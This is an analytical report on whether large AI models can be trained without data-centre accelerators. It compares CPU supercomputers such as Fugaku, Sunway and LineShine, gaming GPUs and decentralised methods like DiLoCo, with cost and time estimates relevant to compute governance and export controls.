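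The same figures raise doubts about the hundredfold saving. To finish the dense version in 20 days, each of the ten CPUs would have to sustain about 35 trillion FLOP/s. Intel introduced matrix units with Sapphire Rapids, and a 56-core chip of that generation running at 2 GHz has a 16-bit peak of about 115 trillion FLOP/s. Ordinary dense training at 30% utilisation would therefore have been about as fast. Dense training on CPUs might not reach 30%, and ThirdAI did not say whether it used the matrix units or how much arithmetic it skipped. But the announcement is no evidence that ThirdAI's algorithm is faster than dense training on the same chips.

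BOLT2.5B appears to be the largest language model that ThirdAI trained this way. The company's pitch moved towards private models that businesses could run on their own machines, as TechHQ's *Like the sound of private, air-gapped LLMs?* describes, and it released a chat application called PocketLLM. (The ThirdAI that raised $3 million in February 2026, according to Entrepreneur India's *Deeptech Startup ThirdAI Bags USD 3 Mn to Expand Operations* (2026), is a different company that diagnoses faults in chip factories.)

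Other CPU-only training has been on a much smaller scale. *FlashLM v4 "Bolt"*, a hobby project, trained a 4.3-million-parameter model on children's stories in two hours using two CPU threads. The model's weights are all −1, 0 or +1, so running it requires addition and subtraction but no multiplication.

CPUs' large memories let them hold very large models, but their arithmetic speed limits how fast they can train them. Tom's Hardware reports that a hobbyist ran a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on a 40-core CPU, at 0.85 tokens a second. Daghaghi and colleagues had hoped that large memories would also let one machine train a model the size of GPT-3, which needs about a terabyte. But even the 128-core CPU with matrix units from the earlier example would need about 90 years to train GPT-3 at 40% utilisation.

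### Skipping work in blocks

Developers of large language models have found a method that suits accelerators and still skips most of a network. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Google introduced a mixture-of-experts network with 137 billion parameters in 2017, before SLIDE was published.

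SLIDE picks individual units, while the router picks whole blocks, and this difference determines which hardware can exploit the saving. Suppose a layer has 128 experts, each token goes to four of them, and a training step covers a million tokens. Each expert then receives about 31,000 tokens on average, far more than the roughly 350 per matrix needed to keep an H100 busy. The chip can gather those tokens and multiply them by the expert's weights in one dense operation. In SLIDE's Amazon test, a training step covered 256 examples, and each example used under 0.5% of the output units. A unit's weights were therefore used for about one example per step on average, so the processor did very little arithmetic for each weight it fetched from memory.

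The block design has its own difficulty, which *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* describes. If each token goes to the experts that score highest for it, some experts can be overloaded while others sit idle, which wastes hardware. If each expert instead takes the tokens that score highest for it, the load is even, but a token's route can then depend on later words in the text, so the model would learn from information it won't have when it is used. Developers accept such complications because the blocks run fast on the chips they own.

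Lookup can also speed up training on GPUs, so a method built on it need not favour CPUs. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the shortest time on Nvidia GPUs. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports that hints retrieved from statistics on short sequences of tokens cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. This is the developer's own account of a tiny model, and such gains may shrink at larger scale.

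### Did today's algorithms win because of today's chips?

Mixture-of-experts models raise the possibility that researchers have settled on algorithms that fit accelerators and neglected better ones that don't. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than other ideas.

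Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to multiplying matrices, and the field advanced quickly only after researchers began training on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs. A more recent example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs.

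*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the worry to generative AI. Chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps. But text diffusion also relies on large matrix multiplications, so it might need accelerators just as much, even if transformers are dominant partly because of hardware.

Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Part of the question is testable for a method like SLIDE. A researcher can imitate the method on a GPU by computing every unit and then setting the unselected ones to zero. This saves no time, but it shows how good a model the method would produce with a given amount of arithmetic. Hardware would be a good explanation for the method's neglect if quality held up at 1% of the arithmetic as transformers grew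 larger and the method was still slower on accelerators, but not if quality fell. SLIDE does well by this standard on product recommendation, but the SLIDE paper does not report the test on transformers.

Even if a new method passed that test, CPUs might lead only temporarily, because manufacturers could build chips for it. Hooker estimated that a next-generation chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Newer designs may cost more, but $80 million is only about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers who write algorithms for sparse hardware also create a market for it, and some chips already support limited forms of sparsity.

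How much a custom chip would improve on an ordinary processor depends on the algorithm. Some cryptocurrencies deliberately use calculations that resist specialised hardware, and the best custom chips for them are reportedly only about three times as good as ordinary ones. An AI method with equally irregular calculations could keep CPUs competitive for longer. If the calculations were more regular, a new kind of accelerator would probably take over after a few years, and until then controls on existing accelerators would miss the hardware that mattered.

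## How far has training on supercomputers without GPUs got?

ThirdAI trained BOLT2.5B on ten CPUs, but some national supercomputers have tens of thousands of CPUs and no GPUs, with networks designed to run one problem across the whole machine. Researchers have trained large neural networks on three of them: Fugaku in Japan, and the new Sunway and LineShine in China. Their results test the weakest assumption in the earlier estimate for a run like Grok 4's, that half a million CPUs could exchange data fast enough to work at 40% of their peak speed. Training on the two Chinese machines has so far reached about 14% to 24% of peak speed.

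### Fugaku

Fugaku belongs to RIKEN, a Japanese research institute that uses it mainly for scientific simulation. Its processor, Fujitsu's A64FX, is a CPU with 32 gigabytes of HBM and wide vector units, but no matrix units. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), which describes a project that ran on both Fugaku and the new Sunway, lists 158,976 of these processors for Fugaku, with a combined 16-bit peak of 2.1 EFLOP/s (2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). Each processor therefore peaks at about 13 trillion FLOP/s, roughly 1/75 of an H100's peak.

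In May 2024 a group of Japanese universities and companies, together with RIKEN, announced Fugaku-LLM. They had trained this language model from scratch on 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes, about 9% of the machine. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 380 billion tokens, so the training took about

6 × 13 billion × 380 billion ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP

That is a tenth of the figure for GPT-3 and about 1/700 of the estimate for GPT-4. The result is still useful evidence because the group finished training the model, whereas most other results from CPU supercomputers are speeds measured over a short run.

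The full Fugaku machine could have done much more training. If training could use 16-bit numbers throughout and reach 20% of peak speed, which may be generous, it would take about 18 months to match the computation used to train GPT-4 and about 38 years to match Grok 4's.

### The new Sunway

China built its first exascale supercomputers (machines that sustain at least 1 EFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers) without announcing them. Morgan (2026) writes in *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* that the new Sunway, also called OceanLight, was rumoured to be running in Qingdao by March 2021. It has 102,400 nodes, each with one SW26010-Pro processor. Each processor has a 16-bit peak of 55 trillion FLOP/s, which gives the machine a total of about 5.7 EFLOP/s. A second Chinese machine from 2021, Tianhe-3, also has no GPUs, but it pairs its CPUs with separate co-processors.

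In 2022 a Chinese team published BaGuaLu, a system for training very large models on this machine. It trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters at just over 1 EFLOP/s, about 18% of the full machine's 16-bit peak. At that speed, a training run of GPT-4's size would take about 230 days, so a CPU-only machine was fast enough, in principle, for such a run the year before OpenAI released GPT-4.

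BaGuaLu is better known for its developers' larger claim, that the system could train a model with 174 trillion parameters, about as many as some estimates of the synapses in a human brain. This figure describes how large a model the machine can hold. At 16 bits each, the parameters alone would fill 348 terabytes, a great deal for an AI cluster but much less than the combined memory of 100,000 nodes. Even if each token used only 1% of the parameters, training the model on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than three years at 1 EFLOP/s. BaGuaLu's developers demonstrated size and speed but did not produce a finished model on either scale.

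The Sunway's network also handicaps mixture-of-experts models. Nodes are joined in groups of 256, and each group has only 48 links to the rest of the machine. If every node in a group sends data outside the group at once, each gets less than a fifth of its normal bandwidth. A mixture-of-experts model spread over the whole machine creates this kind of traffic because it sends tokens to experts on distant nodes in every layer.

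### LineShine

LineShine is much closer to an AI cluster than either of the older machines. It is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen and ranked first in the June 2026 TOP500, a twice-yearly list of supercomputers. Its processor, the LX2, is an Arm CPU that the centre designed with Huawei, according to Morgan. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 22,680 nodes, each with two 304-core LX2s. That makes 13.79 million cores, matching the figure in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Some press reports wrongly give 2.45 million.

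Each LX2 core has a matrix unit that works on 8 × 8 blocks of numbers. If it completes one block of 64 multiplications and 64 additions in each clock cycle, the chip's speed at 1.55 GHz is

304 cores × 128 FLOP × 1.55 billion cycles a second ≈ 60.3 trillion FLOP/s

This equals the 64-bit peak that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give for the LX2 in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. The chip's peak speed therefore appears to come entirely from its matrix units. They put the 32-bit peak at twice as much, 120.6 trillion. If going from 32 to 16 bits doubles the speed again, the 16-bit peak is about 241 trillion per chip and 10.9 EFLOP/s for the whole machine.

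A 16-bit peak of 241 trillion operations a second would be close to the 262 trillion of the 128-core Intel CPU in the earlier example. But each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of HBM that supplies about 4 terabytes a second, more than six times the Intel chip's bandwidth and slightly more than an H100's. Another 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory hold data that the processor uses less often. Network ports built into each LX2's package provide a total of 800 gigabits a second.

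TOP500 ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark in which the computer solves an enormous system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. A related test, HPL-MxP, lets it do most of the work with shorter numbers and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy, so it is a better guide to speed on neural networks. LineShine leads the first ranking and is fourth in the second. The American machine El Capitan, whose AMD MI300A chips combine a CPU with a GPU, makes a useful comparison:

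| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| HPL, 64-bit (EFLOP/s) | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| HPL per watt (billion FLOP/s) | 52 | 61 |
| HPL-MxP, mixed precision (EFLOP/s) | 7.92 | 16.7 |
| Gain from shorter numbers | 3.6 times | 9.2 times |
| HPL-MxP per watt (billion FLOP/s) | 188 | 563 |

The last row assumes that LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts on both tests and that El Capitan draws about 30. At 64 bits, the CPU-based LineShine is only slightly less efficient than the GPU-based El Capitan. With shorter numbers, El Capitan does three times as much computation per watt as LineShine.

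Ranking first on the TOP500 is also weak evidence of having the most computing power for AI, because owners choose whether to enter and the largest AI clusters are not on the list. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes xAI's Colossus 1 as having over 200,000 accelerators and drawing roughly 300 megawatts. If all the accelerators were H100s, their combined peak 16-bit performance would be about 18 times LineShine's.

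### How long a frontier run would take

The fastest training speed reported for LineShine is 1.54 EFLOP/s, on a model with 6.3 billion parameters. In one day at that speed the machine would do more than four times as much arithmetic as the whole of Fugaku-LLM's training took. For GPT-4, the time would be

2 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 1.54 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s ≈ 13 million seconds ≈ 150 days

For a fair comparison, the H100 cluster should draw the same 42.2 megawatts. An H100 alone draws 700 watts, but the figures for Colossus 1 suggest a total of about 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator once host processors, network and cooling are included. The same power would therefore run about 28,000 H100s, which would train at about 11 EFLOP/s if they reached 40% of their 16-bit peak.

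| Training run | FLOP | LineShine | H100s with equal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 54 hours | 7.5 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 150 days | 21 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 290 days | 40 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10 years | 17 months |

The H100s are about seven times as fast for the same power. If LineShine's 42.2 megawatts exclude cooling while the figure for Colossus 1 includes it, the factor is closer to nine.

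Hardware accounts for only part of the gap. The H100 cluster's 16-bit peak is about 2.5 times LineShine's. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from LineShine's lower utilisation, since the run's 1.54 EFLOP/s is about 14% of the machine's estimated peak, assuming that the run used 16-bit numbers and the whole machine. Better software could raise utilisation, and at 40% LineShine would need 53 days to train GPT-4 and three to four years to train Grok 4.

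All the LineShine times are probably optimistic. They assume that the speed measured on a 6.3-billion-parameter model holds for models many times larger, that nothing fails, and that the centre gives the machine to one project for months. Feng and colleagues used 18,432 of LineShine's nodes to simulate a human brain, and researchers on many other scientific projects want time on it too.

A government could easily afford the extra electricity for a training run of GPT-4's size on LineShine instead of H100s. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Matsuoka assumes for American data centres, 150 days of LineShine's power would cost about $12 million, compared with less than $2 million for the H100s. Buying the machine would add far more to the cost.

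Grok 4's training is much harder to match. Doing it in a hundred days at the reported speed would take about 38 LineShines, with 1.7 million LX2 processors and 1,600 megawatts. The earlier estimate for Intel CPUs with matrix units was 550,000 processors, assuming 40% utilisation. The LX2 can do roughly as much arithmetic per chip, so the number is three times higher almost entirely because utilisation is 14%.

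These figures suggest that accelerators are not strictly necessary for a training run at the scale of GPT-4, since one existing machine without them could probably do it in half a year. They also suggest that accelerators are necessary to compete at today's frontier. A developer with a single LineShine would need ten years to repeat a run that xAI completed in 2025, and the result would be worth little by then because training compute is growing fivefold a year.

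### One model on CPUs and on accelerators

The comparison with H100s relies on an assumed utilisation for one machine and a single reported speed for the other. Zhou and colleagues ran a direct test by training the same models with the same framework on LineShine and on the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), which has accelerators.

Their model is an interatomic potential. It takes the positions of the atoms in a material or molecule and predicts the energy and the forces on each atom, which lets chemists simulate how the atoms move without solving the equations of quantum mechanics each time. The largest version is a mixture-of-experts model with 11.5 billion parameters, of which 2.9 billion are active at a time. The results for this version on the two full machines were:

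| | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Processors doing the training | 40,960 LX2 CPUs | 45,056 accelerators |
| 32-bit peak per processor (trillion FLOP/s) | 120.6 | 65.5 |
| Training speed (EFLOP/s) | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Share of 32-bit peak | 24% | 36% |

LineShine was faster than CNIS overall and about 26% faster per processor. This is the best result so far for training without accelerators, but it depends on the precision. A language model can train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, while an interatomic potential needs 32 bits to keep its predictions accurate enough for stable simulations. At 32 bits, an LX2 has almost twice the peak speed of a CNIS accelerator. At 16 bits, the accelerator's peak is 470 trillion FLOP/s and the LX2's is about half that. If each machine reached the same share of its peak as it did at 32 bits, CNIS would train about three times as fast as LineShine with 16-bit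 numbers. This estimate is rough because memory would probably limit both machines at that precision.

Zhou and colleagues also had to do more work to make LineShine fast. PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, lets a GPU calculate and exchange data at the same time, but its CPU version lacks this feature. The team wrote a replacement that uses 32 cores in each group of 38 for calculation, five for communication, and one for the operating system. They also wrote code to move data from ordinary memory into HBM just before the cores need it, because PyTorch's own operations made poor use of the HBM. Their optimisations sped up training of the largest model by a factor of five on LineShine and 2.9 on CNIS. With existing software alone, the gap between the two machines would have been much wider.

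The number of processors was not a serious obstacle to speed. When the team expanded from an eighth of LineShine to the whole machine and increased the data per step in proportion, speed per processor fell by only 10%. When they kept the data per step fixed, it fell by half, because each processor had too little to do between exchanges with the others. A developer can avoid that loss by processing more examples in each step, but the model then learns less from each example. Steps on LineShine grew to about 15,000 examples, against 4,000 on CNIS. In the team's test of learning quality, raising the number from 512 to 4,096 increased the final error in predicted energy by up to 10%, and they do not give a figure for 15,000. Some of LineShine's speed may therefore have gone into less useful training.

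The team fully trained only the smallest model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and ran the two largest only for speed tests of 1,000 steps. The test of the largest model took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, while one pass through the full dataset would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 11 hours at LineShine's measured speed. Among completed training runs on CPU supercomputers, Fugaku-LLM's is therefore still the largest with well-documented figures.

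### The case for doing without GPUs

Some leading figures in supercomputing think CPUs could take over much of this work. Jack Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka make the case in "Do We Still Need GPUs?", a short 2026 paper with a longer empirical companion. Matsuoka, who works at the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku, summarises the argument in his report on the AI industry. He says the better direction is a general-purpose CPU with matrix units, using HBM for speed and ordinary memory for capacity. Such a processor can do the dense arithmetic people buy GPUs for and still run everything else.

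Matsuoka regards LineShine as the first large machine to follow this plan and lead the TOP500. He thinks the machine's timing matters because memory has become very expensive. By his account, memory makes up 40–50% of the cost of an accelerator's components, and the contract price of ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. LineShine uses HBM made in China, so its builders do not compete for the supply that Nvidia and its customers are bidding for.

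He puts the machine a few years behind on the measures that matter for AI, because it gains little from lower-precision numbers and uses an older generation of HBM. He says it is not yet evidence that CPUs run AI models more cheaply, but he claims that doing without GPUs is now a real option at national scale.

The LX2 also needs HBM, which weakens the argument about memory prices. LineShine has about 1.45 petabytes of it, or 0.94 petabytes for each EFLOP/s of training at the reported speed, compared with 0.2 petabytes for the H100 cluster. A developer who moved from H100s to LX2s would need four or five times as much HBM for the same training speed. Even if LineShine reached 40% utilisation, it would need well over 1.5 times as much as the H100s. China's advantage here comes from making its own HBM, and it would apply equally to a Chinese accelerator.

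The case is stronger for institutions with a wide range of work than for companies that only train language models, which have no reason to trade training speed for versatility. LineShine leads the HPCG benchmark, which imitates scientific programs that spend most of their time fetching data, with El Capitan second and Fugaku third. Fugaku comes close to El Capitan on HPCG with only a quarter of its HPL speed. For a national laboratory that runs climate models and also trains interatomic potentials, one machine that does both well may be more useful than an accelerator cluster that trains language models seven times as fast.

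### A CPU with an accelerator's parts

The disagreement is partly about what to call the LX2. It runs an operating system and ordinary programs without a host processor, so it is a CPU by any usual definition. But Morgan compares it and Intel's recent server chips to a CPU-GPU hybrid with the graphics functions removed.

The LX2 has the main features that make accelerators fast: matrix units, HBM, fast links and some support for shorter numbers. AI is also a large part of why CPUs are gaining these features. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (Domke, Vatai et al., 2020), which Matsuoka co-wrote, observed that matrix units were arriving in CPUs as well as other processors, and that deep learning justified the commercial investment in them.

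The clearest remaining difference between general-purpose chips and accelerators is how much of the chip can only be used for low-precision arithmetic. A multiplier built for 64-bit numbers can be divided to handle four 16-bit numbers at once, which makes a chip four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. The processors in Fugaku and the new Sunway have exactly that ratio, and the LX2 appears to have it too. The accelerators in CNIS are 14 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, because their designers added circuits that only low-precision work can use. By this measure the LX2 is still a general-purpose chip. Its matrix units are as useful to physicists as to AI developers, but the machine has only a fraction of the AI speed possible with the same power.

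Fugaku's processor, the A64FX, has HBM but no matrix units, and its peak 16-bit performance is about an eighteenth of the LX2's. Some of that gap comes from the LX2's newer manufacturing, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of what matrix units contribute. It does suggest that CPUs come closer to accelerators in performance as they adopt more of their features.

LineShine is therefore good evidence that frontier-scale training does not need a chip sold as an AI accelerator, but it does little to show that commodity hardware is enough. The LX2 is a custom processor with HBM in its package, and its makers needed advanced chip manufacturing, a domestic supply of HBM and a purpose-built network. A country with all of these could also build accelerators, and the existence of CNIS suggests that China is pursuing both kinds of chip. Regulators therefore have to define which hardware counts,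 including whether export rules cover such CPUs, since a register of AI accelerators would omit a machine that could probably train a GPT-4-scale model in about five months.

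## Could gaming graphics cards take the place of data-centre accelerators?

Gaming cards are sold in ordinary shops, unlike LineShine's custom processor. They have the same kind of matrix units as data-centre GPUs, which makes them the most plausible commodity substitute.

The size of the gap became a point of dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The book suggests that international monitoring could begin with collections of more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Its online appendices argue that such monitoring would have few side effects because the chips are so specialised. They say an H100 costs around $30,000 and runs AI work tens to thousands of times as fast as a consumer CPU.

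A critic replied online that accelerators should be compared with consumer GPUs, since those are the first household products a prohibition would reach. A contributor to the appendices agreed but also defended the comparison with CPUs. The contributor argued that banning the best gaming cards would be tolerable, while banning laptops would be very costly or impossible, so a treaty's designers need to know how both compare with accelerators. The contributor guessed that an H100 was 3 to 300 times as good as most laptops at AI tasks, and probably less than ten times as good as a top gaming card.

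The H100's speed advantage depends on the chip it is compared with and the arithmetic used. An eight-core desktop CPU running at 4 GHz can do about 1 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. The H100's 16-bit peak is about a thousand times higher than that, but only 4.7 times that of the RTX 5090. One participant put the H100 and the cheaper RTX 5080 at about 50 trillion FLOP/s each, which is roughly right for 32-bit arithmetic outside the matrix units. With matrix units and 16-bit numbers, the H100 is about nine times as fast as the RTX 5080.

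In 16-bit arithmetic throughput, the book's threshold of eight advanced GPUs is equivalent to about 38 RTX 5090s. Few households own that many, but a small company or university laboratory could.

### Cheap arithmetic and little memory

The table compares the RTX 5090 with the H100 and the newer B200. The specifications are Nvidia's and exclude the extra speed it advertises for sparse matrices. The prices are approximate, and shops have often charged more than the RTX 5090's launch price.

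| | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | 210 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Peak at 8 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | 419 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 32 | 80 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1.8 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Chip-to-chip links, both directions (gigabytes a second) | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 575 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Price | $2,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 |

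The RTX 5090 gaming card offers about three times as much arithmetic per dollar of purchase price as the H100 and 1.6 times as much as the B200. Eleven RTX 5090s cost about $22,000 and match one B200's arithmetic, but they draw 6.3 kilowatts, compared with one kilowatt for the B200. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $3,700 a year and would cancel out the saving on the purchase price in three and a half years. The buyer also needs more host computers, floor space and cooling.

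Small models show the gaming card at its best. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained a language model with about 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 24 RTX 5090s at first and 96 later, all in one cluster. They put the computing cost at $6,900, or about 31 cents per card-hour. The model approached the performance of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The run took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP in 22,514 card-hours, so each card sustained

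1.7 × 10²² FLOP ÷ (22,514 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

This is about half the card's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which made up most of the computation. In under three weeks of training, the cluster did more than half as much arithmetic as training Fugaku-LLM took on 13,824 nodes.

However, the cards slowed down as the cluster grew. By Luo and colleagues' figures, each card processed about 73 million tokens an hour in the first phase and 58 million in the second, a fall of 20%. The number of examples per step stayed the same, which probably explains much of the loss, as it did on LineShine, but the team also changed how it divided the work.

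### Splitting a model across cards

One RTX 5090 has enough memory to hold the full training state of a model with up to about 2 billion parameters. With Adam, the most common training method, a developer typically stores 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its latest correction, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages. At that rate, Llama 3.1-405B would need about 6.5 terabytes, not counting intermediate results. That is the combined memory of about 200 RTX 5090s or 36 B200s.

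Developers can work around some of this. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2026) describes software that moves data to the computer's ordinary memory and recalculates intermediate results when it needs them again. It can train a 7-billion-parameter model on one gaming card with 16 gigabytes, or a 32-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s, the top gaming card of the previous generation. The software reaches about 50% utilisation, but at half their 8-bit peak, the four cards would still need about six years to train the larger model on 640 billion tokens, a modest amount for its size.

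Faster training requires more cards, and the developer must choose how to split the model among them. Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among several chips, which must combine their partial results several times in every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few whole layers, so data passes between chips only where one chip's layers end and the next chip's begin. Developers usually combine either method with data parallelism, which trains several copies of the model and averages their corrections after each step.

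Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that developers match these methods to link speed. Developers use tensor parallelism inside a server, where chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and the other two methods between servers, where links carry tens of gigabytes a second. Gaming cards lack the fast direct links used inside servers. Their owner can instead connect cards through motherboard slots and buy a data-centre network to link the servers, but that gives up some of the simplicity and low price that made the cards attractive.

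### A frontier run on 1.9 million cards

For a run as large as Grok 4's, suppose that each card achieves 3 × 10¹³ useful FLOP/s. That is about 18% of the RTX 4090's 16-bit peak, which leaves a generous allowance for slow links. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹³ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.9 million cards

About two million RTX 4090s, at 450 watts each, would draw about 0.9 gigawatts, roughly three times the power of xAI's Colossus. The gaming cards alone would cost about $3 billion at their launch price of $1,600 each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus's hardware cost $7 billion.

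Manufacturers ship very roughly 35 million desktop graphics cards a year, so 1.9 million would be about 5% of annual sales. Most are cheaper, slower models with less memory, so the order would be a much larger share of top-model sales. A government could perhaps buy enough over a year or two, but this would raise prices and be hard to hide.

At the speed Luo and colleagues measured, the same run would take only about 290,000 RTX 5090s and 170 megawatts. At their rental price it would cost about $210 million, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Accelerators can use 8-bit numbers too, so this does not show that gaming cards are generally cheaper, but the price of arithmetic does not rule them out. The difficulty is keeping the speed of a 96-card cluster when the model is hundreds of times larger and the cluster thousands of times larger.

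A model the size of Llama 3.1-405B gives an idea of the problem. The 1.9 million cards would form about 9,500 copies of the model, with 200 cards in each. If one step covers 16 million tokens, each copy receives about 1,700 of them and finishes in 0.7 seconds. Each card must then average its share of the corrections with the matching cards in every other copy, which means sending about 8 gigabytes. The time this takes depends on the connection:

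| Connection for each card | Time to send 8 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Data-centre network, 400 gigabits a second | 0.16 seconds |
| Fast office network, 10 gigabits a second | 6.5 seconds |
| Home upload, 60 megabits a second | 18 minutes |

Only the first connection is fast enough to keep the cards busy. The home speed is the typical figure in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The gaming cards would also send about five times as much data in total as 145,000 H100s doing the same run, because more copies of the model have to be kept in sync.

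More chips also bring more failures. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 1.9 million cards would be interrupted about every minute and a half.

A state that put the cards in a few large buildings could buy the network and design the system to tolerate the failures. The result would be close to an ordinary AI data centre, but with slower chips and a larger electricity bill. Using cards where they already are, in homes and offices, would avoid the need for those buildings but would require a different training method.

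### Training over slow links

DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, reduces how often the copies communicate. It works as follows:

1. Every group of chips starts a round with the same parameters.
2. Each group trains on its own text for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each group calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The groups exchange these changes, average them, and apply the average to the shared model before the next round.

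If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θᵣ is group r's model at the end, the update in its simplest form is

new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θᵣ)

With α = 1, the new shared model is the average of the groups' models. In DiLoCo's experiments, groups could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which cuts communication 500-fold. Epoch AI calculates that without such methods, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

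Later methods also shrink each exchange. SparseLoCo divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. The sender keeps whatever it left out and adds it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. Another successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting.

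In exchange for these savings, training becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. Extending that trend to 10,000 groups suggests that the run would need six times as much arithmetic to reach the same quality. The 9,500 copies in the example above would therefore need about 11 million cards and 5 gigawatts. Nobody has tested the trend anywhere near that scale.

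DiLoCo also doesn't solve the memory problem, because each group must hold the whole model. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, addresses this by running a pipeline over the internet. Each participant's card holds only one stage of the model, and the system compresses the data passed between stages about a hundredfold. Cards that hold the same stage stay in sync by averaging a small part of their parameters in the background. This design suits larger models better, because wider layers give each card more arithmetic to do for each byte it sends. Doubling the width of the layers roughly doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the arithmetic.

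### What the largest runs ran on

Decentralised training can mean pooling gaming cards or pooling scattered data-centre GPUs, but only pooling gaming cards provides evidence about commodity hardware. The table includes Puro-2B for scale, although its cards were all in one cluster. The FLOP figures are six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
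|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Node0-7.5B (September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 groups, normally with at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, and Pluralis' own machines |
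| Puro-2B (August 2026) | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²² | 24 to 96 RTX 5090s in one cluster |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Home GPUs and rented machines |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs, which used scattered data-centre GPUs. Anyone could join, and at least 70 participants did, but the organisers expected each to bring eight B200s because the model needs about 1,150 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. That fits in the 1,440 gigabytes of eight B200s but not in the 256 gigabytes of eight RTX 5090s.

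The run went well technically. Groups trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging changes, so they spent about 94.5% of the time computing. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama-2-70B, which Meta had trained alone on almost twice as much text. Llama-2-70B did better on some other tests, and it dates from 2023. Covenant-72B's training took about 1.5 times as much compute as GPT-3's, but only about a fortieth of GPT-4's and a thousandth of Grok 4's.

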